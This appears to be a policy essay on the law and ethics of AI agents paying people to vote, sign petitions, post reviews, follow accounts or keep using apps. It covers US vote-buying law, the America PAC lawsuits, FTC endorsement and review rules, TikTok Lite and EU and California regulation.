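Although this makes votes a poor purchase, the offers can still do harm, because some people will keep their side of the bargain out of a sense of obligation. A buyer can also pay people to vote or to stay home, which is easier to check. American election records show who voted, though not how, so an agent could check the public record before paying. Paying an opponent's supporters to abstain is therefore easier to enforce than paying them to switch sides.

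Photographs, the usual proof of work on RentAHuman, are another way to get around the secret ballot. A picture of a marked ballot would give an agent evidence of how someone voted, which the secret ballot is meant to keep from vote buyers. An agent should never request such a picture or pay for one that someone sends unasked.

A buyer can also influence the result without asking anyone how they voted. Suppose an agent predicts that 80% of a group supports its operator's candidate, and its payments bring out 1,000 members of the group who would otherwise have stayed home. The candidate gains about 800 votes and the opponent about 200, which improves the candidate's margin by about 600. Everyone paid still votes freely and in secret, but the agent has bought that improvement by choosing whom to pay. A reviewer who read only the wording of the offer would see a neutral payment for turnout.

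### Why ban it?

Almost nobody defends vote buying, but it is hard to say what is wrong with a sale that both sides want. The law review article *Vote Buying* (Hasen, 2000) examines arguments from equality, efficiency and inalienability, and finds the reasons for the ban more open to dispute than they may first appear. An agent that can make thousands of small offers strengthens some of these arguments more than others.

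The equality argument is that rich people would buy votes and poor people would sell them, so political power would follow wealth even more closely than it does now. An agent makes this worse because it can bargain with each person separately. If 10,000 voters have lowest acceptable prices spread evenly between $0 and $100, a buyer who wants 2,000 votes and has to offer everyone the same price must pay $20 each, or $40,000. An agent that discovers each person's lowest price pays the same 2,000 people an average of $10, or $20,000, and the people who need money most get the least.

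The equality argument cannot by itself explain why paying a voter $5 is a crime, because the law lets rich people gain unequal influence over elections in other ways. For example, they can spend heavily on advertising and buy far more of it than anyone else.

The efficiency argument explains more. Selling a vote can benefit both the buyer and a seller who doesn't care about the election, but the result also binds everyone who wasn't part of the sale. Suppose a policy would be worth $1 million to one company and would cost each of a town's 100,000 voters $50, or $5 million in total. Each voter knows that their own vote will almost certainly not decide the result, so selling it for $5 looks like a good deal. The company can buy just over half the votes for about $250,000 and profit by about $750,000, while the town receives that $250,000 and loses $5 million.

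Before agents, striking 50,000 separate bargains would have required many canvassers, some of whom would have revealed the scheme. An agent removes most of that labour, which was a real obstacle. The secret ballot still gets in the way, as does the risk of exposure when so many people have seen an offer. Agents strengthen this argument more than any of Hasen's others.

According to the inalienability argument, a vote is not the voter's private property. Voting is a way for a community to decide something together, and something is lost when people sell their part in the decision for private gain. The argument applies however small the payment or few the offers, to a single 50-cent credit as much as to a mass campaign. A sceptic could reply that people already vote for private gain when they choose the candidate who will cut their taxes. Defenders of the argument would then have to explain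 how a tax cut differs from a bribe.

All three arguments are weaker against paying for turnout alone. If everyone in the country could collect $5 for voting, poor people might vote more, no buyer would control the result, and voters would still choose for themselves. There is a reasonable case for a government doing this, but it doesn't extend to a private agent, which can choose whom to pay and so raise turnout for one side.

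### Promises in public and payments in private

Candidates often promise voters money. *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (The Washington Post, 2021) discusses a congressional candidate, Cherfilus-McCormick, who promised that her victory would put more money in voters' pockets. The article calls this a legal gimmick and quotes the legal scholar Pamela Karlan's remark that candidates may buy votes "wholesale but not retail".

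The leading case is *Brown v. Hartlage*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. Brown, a candidate for local office in Kentucky, had pledged to take a lower salary if elected. A Kentucky law (reproduced in Princeton University's *Regulation of Campaign Promises and Access to the Ballot*) barred candidates from promising anyone money or anything else of value in return for their vote or support. In an earlier case, a Kentucky court had held that promising a pay cut could break this law because taxpayers would receive the savings.

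In *Brown v. Hartlage*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected Brown's pledge. According to the case summary, Brown had made the pledge openly, so an opponent could criticise it and voters could examine it. The benefit would have gone to people as taxpayers or citizens, whether or not they voted for him. The Court contrasted this with a candidate who privately promises to pay voters "from his own pocketbook".

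Voting for a tax cut differs from accepting a $5 credit for a political act. Voters get the tax cut only if enough people support it, and those who voted against it get it too, whereas the credit is paid for the recipient's own act, whatever anyone else does.

Publishing an agent's offer would therefore not be enough to make it lawful. Opponents could criticize a public offer of $5 to everyone who votes, but the money would still come from the operator and depend on voting. A campaign could also use an agent to send each voter a different policy promise, such as repairs to their own street. The campaign would pay no one, but opponents could not answer promises they never saw. Such messages might well be legal, though much of the Court's reason for protecting Brown's pledge would not apply to them.

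### Elon Musk's payments

The best-known recent test of these rules was a petition campaign that involved no AI. In October 2024, America PAC, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) founded by Elon Musk, asked registered voters in seven closely contested states to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. The committee offered signers $47 and later $100, plus payments for each registered voter they recruited (Fortune, 2025). On 19 October, Musk announced that one signer a day, chosen "randomly", would also win $1 million. The committee eventually gave $18 million to 18 people, according to a CNN report carried by Dawn.

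Payment required signing a petition, which neither federal statute mentions. But only registered voters qualified, so anyone who wasn't registered would have had to register to get the money, which looks uncomfortably close to paying for registration. Votebeat (2024), a news site that covers election administration, raised the offer as possible vote buying and described the federal ban as "quite sweeping". The lawsuits that followed focused on other questions.

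Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued to stop the $1 million awards, calling them an illegal lottery. Musk's lawyer answered that the winners were "not chosen by chance" because the committee had selected them to be its paid spokespeople. On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, a Pennsylvania judge refused to halt the awards.

Two petition signers from Arizona brought proposed class actions in a federal court in Texas, saying that they had been promised a random draw. According to *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), one complaint used the lawyer's statement as evidence of fraud. Its plaintiff said she had given her personal details because she believed she had an equal chance of winning. The petition had asked for a name, an email address, a postal address and a mobile number, so the committee gained contact details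 even from people who won nothing.

On 18 August 2026, Judge Robert Pitman let the fraud claim in one of the cases continue but dismissed its breach-of-contract claim (CleanTechnica, *Famous US Automaker Faces The Music As Million-Dollar Vote Scheme Goes South*, 2026). In October, the parties agreed to settle both cases, subject to the court's approval (Scarcella, *Elon Musk agrees to settle lawsuits over 2024 election lottery*, 2026). They did not disclose the terms. Musk and the committee deny the allegations, and no court has found them liable.

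In a separate lawsuit, three people alleged that the committee had not paid them in full for signing and recruiting. They expected more than 100 others to join the suit, with more than $5 million owed in total. An agent could easily create both problems by advertising a draw it never holds and promising more in referral fees than its wallet can cover.

Musk's payments in Wisconsin came closer to paying for votes. In March 2025, shortly before a state Supreme Court election, America PAC offered $100 to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges", and another $100 for each voter they referred. Musk supported the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. A few days before the election, Musk posted that a rally in Green Bay would be open only to people who had voted, and that two of them would receive $1 million each "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote".

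Within a day, Musk replaced the post. ABC News' *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says* (2026) reports that under the new terms, people had to sign the petition to attend, and the money would go to people who would advocate for it. The amount and the rally stayed the same. Wisconsin's attorney general sued to stop the giveaway, but the state courts refused, and Musk handed over the two cheques on 30 March. Schimel lost by 10 percentage points.

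Because this was a state race, the later cases concerned Wisconsin's own law against election bribery. Raw Story's *Elon Musk escapes bribery suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in one case said the law forbids offering anyone more than $1 to get them to vote. In July 2026 the state's elections commission, which has three Democrats and three Republicans, voted 5–1 to refer two complaints to a prosecutor. *Elon Musk's $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the commission found probable cause that Musk had broken the law by making the first post.

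The special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, a Democrat, declined to bring charges in August. He did not expect a jury to convict, given Musk's intent, the second post and the fact that nobody had received anything for voting. Gruenke said that without the famous name and the large sum, this was a "poorly worded statement" that Musk had corrected.

Gruenke may have been right about a jury, but an operator shouldn't count on the same leniency. An agent could send 50,000 personal offers in the time it took Musk to change one post, and deleting the instruction would not remove those messages from people's phones. Some recipients might already have voted because of the offer. The commission and the prosecutor disagreed only about a withdrawn offer, and neither suggested that paying people for voting would have been lawful.

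In November 2026, Judge Marc Hammer dismissed a civil suit by two voters and a watchdog group, the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign. He ruled that they lacked standing, meaning that they had not suffered the kind of personal injury that allows someone to sue. He found that neither the harm to Wisconsin's democracy nor the extra time and money the group had spent was concrete enough. *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) reports that Hammer called the group's extra time and spending "par for the course" in an election season.

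Musk has avoided both a conviction and a finding of liability, but these outcomes give an operator little reassurance. Hammer ruled on who may sue, and Gruenke's decision concerned what a jury would believe. If ordinary voters cannot sue, enforcement depends mostly on public officials, and an operator cannot be sure that they won't act.

Apart from any concern about bribery, the petition payments are objectionable because they can make signatures a less reliable sign of what people believe. Musk's lawyers described the Wisconsin payments as "intended to generate a grassroots movement", but offering $100 per signature also attracts people who want the money. According to Fortune (2024), Robert Alvarez, a signer who sued over the 2024 awards, supported Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent. Alvarez said he supported free speech and gun rights, so his signature wasn't false, but anyone who took the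 total as a count of Trump's supporters would have wrongly included him.

### What should an agent do?

Offers often combine several acts. Votebeat reports that in 2024 a company offered to pay people who made a plan to vote and posted insults about Donald Trump. Experts disagreed about whether this was vote buying, and the company appears to have ended the offer. An agent should judge such an offer by its most restricted act, because adding a legal act to an illegal one doesn't make the payment legal.

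Even a paid survey can reward people for voting. Suppose an agent announces before an election that it will pay $5 for a short interview with anyone who has voted. The fee is for the answers, but only voters can earn it. It would be safer to interview voters and non-voters for the same fee, and to invite them after the polls close.

Paying people to register others to vote is a separate case, because the payment is for work. But if an agent pays them for each completed form, they have a reason to invent voters. Paying them by the hour removes most of that incentive.

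The defaults below are stricter than federal law in several respects because an agent often cannot tell which offices are on a stranger's ballot or which state's rules apply, and other countries have different rules. Refusing to pay also does voters little harm, since the agent can still explain registration deadlines, find a polling station or help with a form for free. If an operator has a lawful reason to pay for turnout in a purely local election, a lawyer can check the plan and a person can make the offers.

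| Political act | Position in the United States | Suggested default for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, abstaining or choosing a candidate | Paying or offering to pay is a federal crime when a federal candidate is on the ballot; state laws cover other elections | Never offer or pay anything, including credits and prize draws; never accept a photograph of a ballot |
| Registering to vote | Section 10307(c) forbids payment in the same way | Never offer or pay anything; help with the form for free |
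| Signing a petition | Neither federal statute mentions it, but limiting the offer to registered voters is risky; state law may add rules, especially for petitions with legal force | Do not pay for signatures or for recruiting signers |
| Attending a rally or meeting | Neither statute mentions it, but a reward only for people who have voted may be illegal | Do not pay people to swell a crowd; allow a flat fee for a discussion group open to all views |
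| Posting a political message | Neither statute covers a post by itself; disclosure rules may apply | Do not pay for political posts |
| Answering a poll | Neither statute covers a fee that does not depend on registering or voting | Allow a flat fee for any answer, with neutral questions and a named sponsor |

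## Payments for endorsements, reviews and followers

Most of what an agent might pay people to say is about products, which vote-buying law doesn't cover. If an agent offers someone $10 to recommend a podcast, the main American rules come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and allows paid recommendations on certain conditions. The operator has to work out whether the payee has a connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect. If so, the payee has to disclose it where readers will see it. If the recommendation is a customer review, the payment can't depend on what the review says.

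These rules are in two documents. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive business practices. The Guides aren't themselves binding, but an operator who ignores them risks a case under the Act. The reviews rule, in force since 21 October 2024, is narrower and binding, and courts can fine a business that knowingly breaks it.

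### Is there a connection to disclose?

A material connection is a link between endorser and seller, such as payment, that could affect how an audience weighs the endorsement. Under the Guides, the endorser must disclose it if a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about it or expect it. Free products also count, even if they are unrelated to the product being endorsed, and so does the chance of winning a prize. In one of the Guides' examples, a student earns points for posting about a company and exchanges them for concert tickets. An agent that pays people in credits or tokens creates much the same kind of connection.

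Whether an endorser must disclose a payment depends on whether the audience expects it. A film star can take $1 million to praise a snack in a television commercial without mentioning the money, because viewers assume that stars are paid for this. People don't assume that a stranger with 200 followers was paid $10 to recommend a podcast, so the stranger has to disclose the $10. Under the Guides, some connections are too small to matter, but the text on disclosure sets no dollar threshold. An agent would be unwise to rely on this exception, since the $10 may be the only reason the post exists.

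An endorsement can be made without words. When a game developer pays a popular player to stream its new game, and the player seems to enjoy it, the stream is an endorsement. A tag can also be an endorsement, so an agent that pays someone to photograph a shop front and tag the shop may have bought one.

Whether an endorsement needs a disclosure can also depend on when people learn they might benefit. In another example, an advertiser films customers giving their opinions of a restaurant's new burger. If a sign on the door told them about the filming, the advertisement has to disclose that they knew, because people hoping to appear on television may praise the burger more. If they knew nothing about the filming or any payment until after they answered, the advertisement needs no disclosure, even if the advertiser then pays to use the clips. An agent might try to copy this by collecting opinions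 first and then sending everyone a surprise $10. That would work only until people began to expect the money, which would happen quickly if the agent did it every week.

### Where does the disclosure go?

The Guides require a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", which means hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. On social media it must also be unavoidable. A disclosure that appears only on an influencer's profile page, or only after a click on "more", fails this test because people can see the post without seeing the disclosure. A platform's own disclosure label may not be enough either, as in the Guides' example of a label in small white text on a pale background, in a post that disappears after five seconds.

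The people who see a post must be able to notice and understand its disclosure. If the claim is spoken, the disclosure should be too. The disclosure must be in the same language as the advertisement, and it is inadequate if people can read it on a computer but not on a phone. An agent that recruits payees in twelve languages therefore needs a disclosure in each of them.

A disclosure can be short. In answers to questions about the reviews rule, FTC staff suggest that "#Ad" could work at the start of a text-only post, though people might miss it in a video. The disclosure needn't give every detail of the deal, but it can't leave out the important part. If a developer gives a reviewer a 99-cent app and $50, "I got this app for free" is misleading because it omits the $50.

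Before it pays, an agent can open the post as a phone would display it, look for the disclosure, and ask for a correction if needed. Making payment depend on the disclosure puts a condition on what the payee says publicly, but they remain free to say whatever they think of the product.

### What disclosure can't fix

The reviews rule bans a business from giving anything of value for a consumer review on the condition, stated or implied, that the review expresses a particular sentiment. The ban covers negative reviews of a competitor as well as positive reviews of the business itself. FTC staff say a business can't pay for five-star reviews even if the reviewers disclose the payment.

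An agent is most likely to get the implied condition wrong. The staff's example is an offer of a $5 coupon that begins "Tell us how much you loved your visit". A customer who hated the visit would reasonably conclude that they didn't qualify, even though the offer doesn't explicitly require praise. A language model asked to write a friendly invitation could easily produce this sentence and send it to 5,000 people.

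The ban applies to consumer reviews, meaning evaluations on a site or page that collects them, but not to posts that a business hires an influencer to write. A company can pay an influencer for a favourable post if the influencer discloses the payment and means what they say. The distinction makes some sense, because shoppers treat a page of reviews as a rough sample of customers, whereas a labelled post is one person's advertisement. It also means an agent that offers $10 for a favourable post may be acting lawfully, while one that offers $5 for a favourable rating is not.

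The rule has other gaps. It bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, such as a review of a kettle they never used, but not reviews that misrepresent their opinion. It also doesn't forbid paying a customer to delete a bad review, or asking only customers who seem happy for reviews. A business that exploits any of these gaps could still violate the general ban on deceptive or unfair practices. The Guides require every endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and under FTC guidance, an endorser also can't make a claim that the seller couldn't legally make.

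Even honest, properly disclosed paid reviews can mislead once a site averages them with unpaid ones. A kettle might have 40 unpaid ratings averaging 3.6 stars. If an agent then pays 20 customers $10 each for their honest opinions, and their ratings average 4.4, perhaps because the payment made them more generous, the overall average rises to almost 3.9. Even if all 20 reviews disclose the payment in their first line, a shopper comparing kettles on a search page sees only the overall average. Under the Guides, if paid reviews materially raise the average, the seller will probably need a disclosure beside it as well.

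When the FTC was writing its reviews rule, one consumer group proposed that a review requiring disclosure should count towards a product's average rating only if the average carried a disclosure too. Another wanted employees' ratings left out of averages altogether. The FTC declined to add either requirement (Federal Register, 2024). An operator who controls the page can still leave paid ratings out of the average, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to include them.

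Disclosure also doesn't tell readers how much to discount a paid opinion. Someone who learns that a reviewer received $10 may ignore the label, or dismiss a sincere review. Disclosure may even make some payees less careful, if they feel that warning readers gives them permission to exaggerate. Making the payment independent of the opinion removes the main reason to exaggerate, so operators should give it higher priority than disclosure, even where the law requires only disclosure.

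Individual disclosures can also leave readers unaware that other people were paid, and this problem grows with the number of payees. If an agent pays 300 people $10 each to post about a podcast in the same week, each post might truthfully disclose its author's payment without mentioning the other 299. A reader who sees one post wouldn't learn that the podcast suddenly seems to be everywhere because of the other paid posts. The operator could ask each payee to write "paid as part of a campaign", which is only slightly longer than "paid".

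### Who is responsible?

Under the Guides, an advertiser can be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser isn't. When an agent makes the payments, the advertiser will normally be its operator. Advertisers should tell endorsers what to disclose, monitor whether they disclose it, and act when they don't. These steps don't guarantee protection, but the Guides say that good faith and effective monitoring should make a case less likely.

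Intermediaries can also be liable, including agencies and review brokers that hire and direct endorsers who fail to disclose that they were paid. A company that runs review campaigns for clients through an AI agent would fit this description. A marketplace such as RentAHuman is a less obvious case, because it may only display an offer that somebody else wrote.

FTC staff say that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the reviews rule for what they write or for accepting money for a five-star review. But under the Guides, endorsers may be liable for failing to disclose a connection. The FTC has much better targets than a person who earned $10, but an operator should still tell payees about this risk.

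Liability often depends on what a business knew or should have known. A business that buys reviews has no general duty to investigate each one, but it can't ignore clear warnings. The staff's examples are reviews that appear too soon after purchase for anyone to have tried the product, and reviews of the wrong product. An agent will usually have the purchase date, the review and the time of payment in its records, so it would be hard for the operator to argue that nobody could have noticed a review posted minutes after the purchase.

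To win civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the defendant actually knew the practice was deceptive or unfair and that the rule prohibited it, or that such knowledge was fairly implied, according to the Federal Register notice. An operator who never read the agent's offers might argue that it lacked this knowledge. That defence would be weak if the operator had chosen not to look, and weaker still if a payee had complained.

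### Enforcement and penalties

The FTC rarely enforced the reviews rule at first. By December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it had alleged a violation in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, and that case was mainly about false earnings claims. That month it sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) warned that a business can break the rule on hiding bad reviews even if it has hired another company to handle its reviews. The FTC would probably treat an operator who leaves the job to an AI agent the same way.

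Two larger cases followed. *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, called them potentially the tip of an iceberg. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of offering free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews on its own website and elsewhere. Employees also allegedly wrote several thousand reviews that appeared to come from customers. According to the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, the complaint alleged that TruHeight bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, which bots then used to post comments. The FTC later finalised a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest.

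In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home repair company. The FTC, which had referred the case, said the company created thousands of listings for local businesses that didn't exist and invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones. The government is seeking civil penalties under the rule. These cases weren't borderline, so an operator can't learn much from them about how the FTC would treat a sloppy but honest review campaign.

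In the largest recent settlement, the fast-fashion retailer Shein agreed on 24 November 2026 to pay $100 million over FTC allegations about shipping times, the origin of its cotton and the authenticity of its customer reviews. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the order also bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account.

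The FTC's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* sets the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each of 100 paid five-star reviews as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, for reviews that might have cost the operator $500. TruHeight's order shows that a business can pay far less than it nominally owes.

The FTC has been more lenient with companies that make AI writing tools. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce fake ones. Mondaq reports that after President Trump's executive order on AI, the agency reviewed the case and decided that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the ban unduly burdened innovation. This is good news for a developer whose general-purpose agent someone else misuses, but not for the operator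 who misuses it.

Other countries are dealing with the same trade. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who openly recruit people on Facebook to write five-star reviews in exchange for free products or commissions, and specialised websites that coordinate reviewers or bots. Singapore's competition regulator alleges that one provider combined AI-written reviews, paid reviewers recruited on Telegram, and a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings. About 100 businesses used the service, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). An AI agent that can make payments could run almost every part of it.

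Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforce consumer law directly. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an update from the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports 20 investigations by October 2026 and more than £11.8 million in fines since April. On 24 November, when Meta launched its Muse personal agent in Britain, the CMA (2026) repeated that AI agents are subject to the same consumer law as any other product. Businesses must give consumers clear information and must not mislead them or omit anything important. A review that hides a £10 payment would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

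### Paid political influencers

Readers have less protection when an influencer is paid to promote a political candidate. The Guides cover endorsements of a product, defined as a "product, service, brand, company, or industry", which doesn't include candidates, parties or ballot measures. The reviews rule covers reviews and testimonials about businesses and what they sell, and it bans fake followers only when they are used for a commercial purpose. These rules therefore don't require an influencer who takes $5,000 to praise a senator to disclose the payment, though the Guides would require it for a brand of vitamins. Election law may add other duties, often more for the campaign than for the influencer.

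An oil company's agent that pays people to praise the oil industry is buying endorsements, because an industry counts as a product. If the agent instead pays those people to oppose a carbon tax, the definition of an endorsement probably doesn't cover their posts, even though the company benefits just as much and readers know no more about who paid.

There is a serious argument for regulating political speech more lightly, because a government that can decide which political posts need labels, and punish people who get the label wrong, could use that power against its critics. That argument supports limiting what the government can demand, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to hide a payment. Readers arguably need the disclosure more in politics, because they can't undo a vote the way they can return a product. Even with a label, paid posts can make a minority view look popular, so the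 safer default is still not to buy them.

### Offering 500 people $1 each to follow an account

This offer closely resembles one of the tasks on RentAHuman. It probably doesn't count as buying fake followers under the reviews rule. The rule bans buying or selling "fake indicators of social media influence" that the buyer or seller knew or should have known were fake. Fake indicators include followers that come from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts that belong to no real person, and any that otherwise don't reflect a real person's "activities, opinions, findings, or experiences". The 500 people are real, and following the account is one of their activities, though it may not reflect their opinion of it.

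A consumer organisation noticed this gap and asked the FTC to drop the word "fake", so that the ban would cover paid engagement from real accounts unless viewers could see that it was paid for. The FTC refused, saying in the Federal Register notice that using paid indicators "is not necessarily deceptive in all cases" and that the request went beyond the scope of the rule.

The remaining rule is the general ban on deception, under which the use of the followers matters more than the purchase. The Guides treat it as deceptive when a motivational speaker buys fake followers to impress potential clients. If the operator's account grows from 200 followers to 700 and the operator quotes the 700 to a sponsor, about 71% of that audience followed for the dollar. The sponsor would surely want to know this, and the FTC could treat the pitch as deceptive even though every follower is a real person.

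The agent also has to check that 500 paid follows come from 500 different people. At $1 a follow, a worker with 40 accounts can earn $40 in a few minutes. Those accounts are likely to count as fake, and 40 payments to the same wallet would be a warning that the operator should have noticed. The worker could also be breaking the rule, which bans selling fake followers as well as buying them.

When the agent makes the offer to the 500 people, it should say who is paying and why. A follow can't include a disclosure, so only the operator can inform everyone else, for example by writing "We paid 500 people $1 each to follow this account" in the account's profile and telling any sponsor the same. Few operators would want to publish that sentence, and those who wouldn't should not make the offer.

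### Offering $10 for an honest review

The Guides include an example close to this offer. A company that sells car products gives customers a free item, such as jumper cables, and $30 for posting a review on its website. The company makes clear, and customers understand, that they can write a negative review without bad consequences. This is acceptable if each review clearly discloses both the free product and the money. If reviewers believe a negative review would have bad consequences for them, disclosure isn't enough.

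An agent could make its offer like this: "I'm an AI agent working for Northway Kettles. Northway will pay you $10 for a review of the kettle you bought in May, whether you liked it or not. Please begin the review with 'Northway paid me $10 for this review.'" The agent should invite buyers without checking who seemed satisfied, and confirm that each one has the kettle. It should pay as soon as the review is posted with the disclosure, and give one-star reviewers the same chance of further work as anyone else.

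The reviewer makes the disclosure in the review. The operator is responsible for asking for it, checking that it appears and following up if it doesn't. If the paid ratings noticeably raise the kettle's average, the operator must also add a note beside the average or leave those ratings out. On somebody else's review site, the operator may not be able to do either. The site may also ban paid reviews, so the agent needs to check before it offers anyone money.

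### Does the agent have to say it is an AI?

The FTC's disclosure requirements for endorsements cover the connection between the endorser and the seller. Readers of a kettle review need to know that Northway paid for it, whether a marketing assistant or an AI agent sent the $10, so "Northway paid me $10" is normally enough in the review itself. FTC staff also say that the reviews rule has no blanket ban on AI-generated avatars in marketing.

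Separate laws on chatbots, however, may require the agent to tell the payee that it is an AI, and it should do so even where they don't. Someone deciding whether to accept $10 may want to know whether a person has read the offer, and whom to contact if the money doesn't arrive. The agent should therefore also name its operator, and it must never pose as a fellow customer.

An agent can't avoid these questions by writing the review itself. It has never used the kettle, and a review in the name of a customer who doesn't exist is fake under the rule, even if it describes the kettle accurately.

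## Payments for attention, continued use and healthy habits

When an agent pays someone to watch a video alone at home, there is usually nobody else to mislead, unlike with a paid review, which can mislead everyone who reads it. The main concern is how the payment affects the viewer's own time, opinions and habits. Many people who join a gym would like to go more often, and a few dollars may help them do so. But an operator can also use small payments to keep people on an app they would rather put down.

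### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends to join. Lacourt's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (2024) describes the programme as aimed at users over 18, who could exchange their points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok coins, which are used to tip creators.

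None of these tasks required users to hold an opinion, but the payments still bought engagement, meaning time, attention, clicks, follows, ratings or return visits given to a product or message. The likes are an exception to the rule that nobody else is misled, because creators normally take a like to mean that somebody enjoyed the video.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, raised concerns about the programme under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on, for example, users' mental health. They must send the assessment to the Commission and take steps to reduce the risks. According to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok had not sent an assessment.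 The Commission was worried that the points could stimulate addictive behaviour, particularly in minors. The over-18 limit did little to ease this concern because the Commission was already investigating whether TikTok checked ages effectively.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made both commitments legally binding on 5 August. If TikTok breaks either one, it breaches the DSA, and the Commission can fine it without making a new argument about addiction. The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the DSA.

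The Commission's case was that TikTok had launched the points without first finding out whether they were addictive, and it never established that they were. CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* summarises the case as suspected infringements of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Those articles apply only to very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the operator of a small agent does not have to report to the Commission.

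An agent could run a more worrying version of the scheme by learning what payment each user will accept for another half hour of use, and raising the offer when that user seems about to leave. Assessing the risks of a single points table would be of little use, because each user would face a different one.

### New European proposals

After TikTok Lite, which paid people in vouchers, the Commission turned to designs that reward them only with more content. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought this constant supply of new videos could put people in "autopilot mode". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. TikTok called the finding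 "categorically false".

Two more sets of preliminary findings followed. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the July set concerned the protection of minors. The European Commission announced the other set on 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concerned repeated recommendations of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer, so these cases don't yet establish where the legal limit is for operators.

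The Commission has also proposed two laws, neither of which is in force. They are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, covers AI companions that minors can use. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent, and this duty would extend to general chatbots (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

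The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would apply to adults too. Its Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves the work to users, as cookie banners do. The Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models.

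A less conspicuous clause in the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act could matter more for payments. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the term EU consumer law uses for choices such as whether to buy. If the final law keeps this clause, a company that misleads someone into staying for another hour could be committing an unfair commercial practice even though the person spends nothing.

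Some critics, such as the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), reject the whole category of addictive features. ITIF argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that defining addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive", but it does less to weaken the case against paying for screen time, which doesn't depend on a diagnosis. People keep reading a gripping novel because they want to. If an app has to pay people to stay, the extra hours are no evidence that they enjoy it, and some may be neglecting something they would have preferred to do.

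### Rewards from companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 concerns companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to keep up something like a friendship with their users. The California Assembly's *SB 243* describes an early version of the bill that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging users to engage more.

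Unpredictable rewards make it harder to stop. Suppose an app pays $1 after every tenth conversation. A user who has just received a dollar knows that the next nine conversations will earn nothing, so this is an easy time to stop. If the app instead pays at random, as slot machines do, with a one-in-ten chance of $1 per conversation, the operator pays the same on average, but the next conversation is always as likely to pay as the last one.

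The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as approved by the governor on 13 October 2025, omits the clause and contains nothing about rewards or engagement. Its closest provision requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

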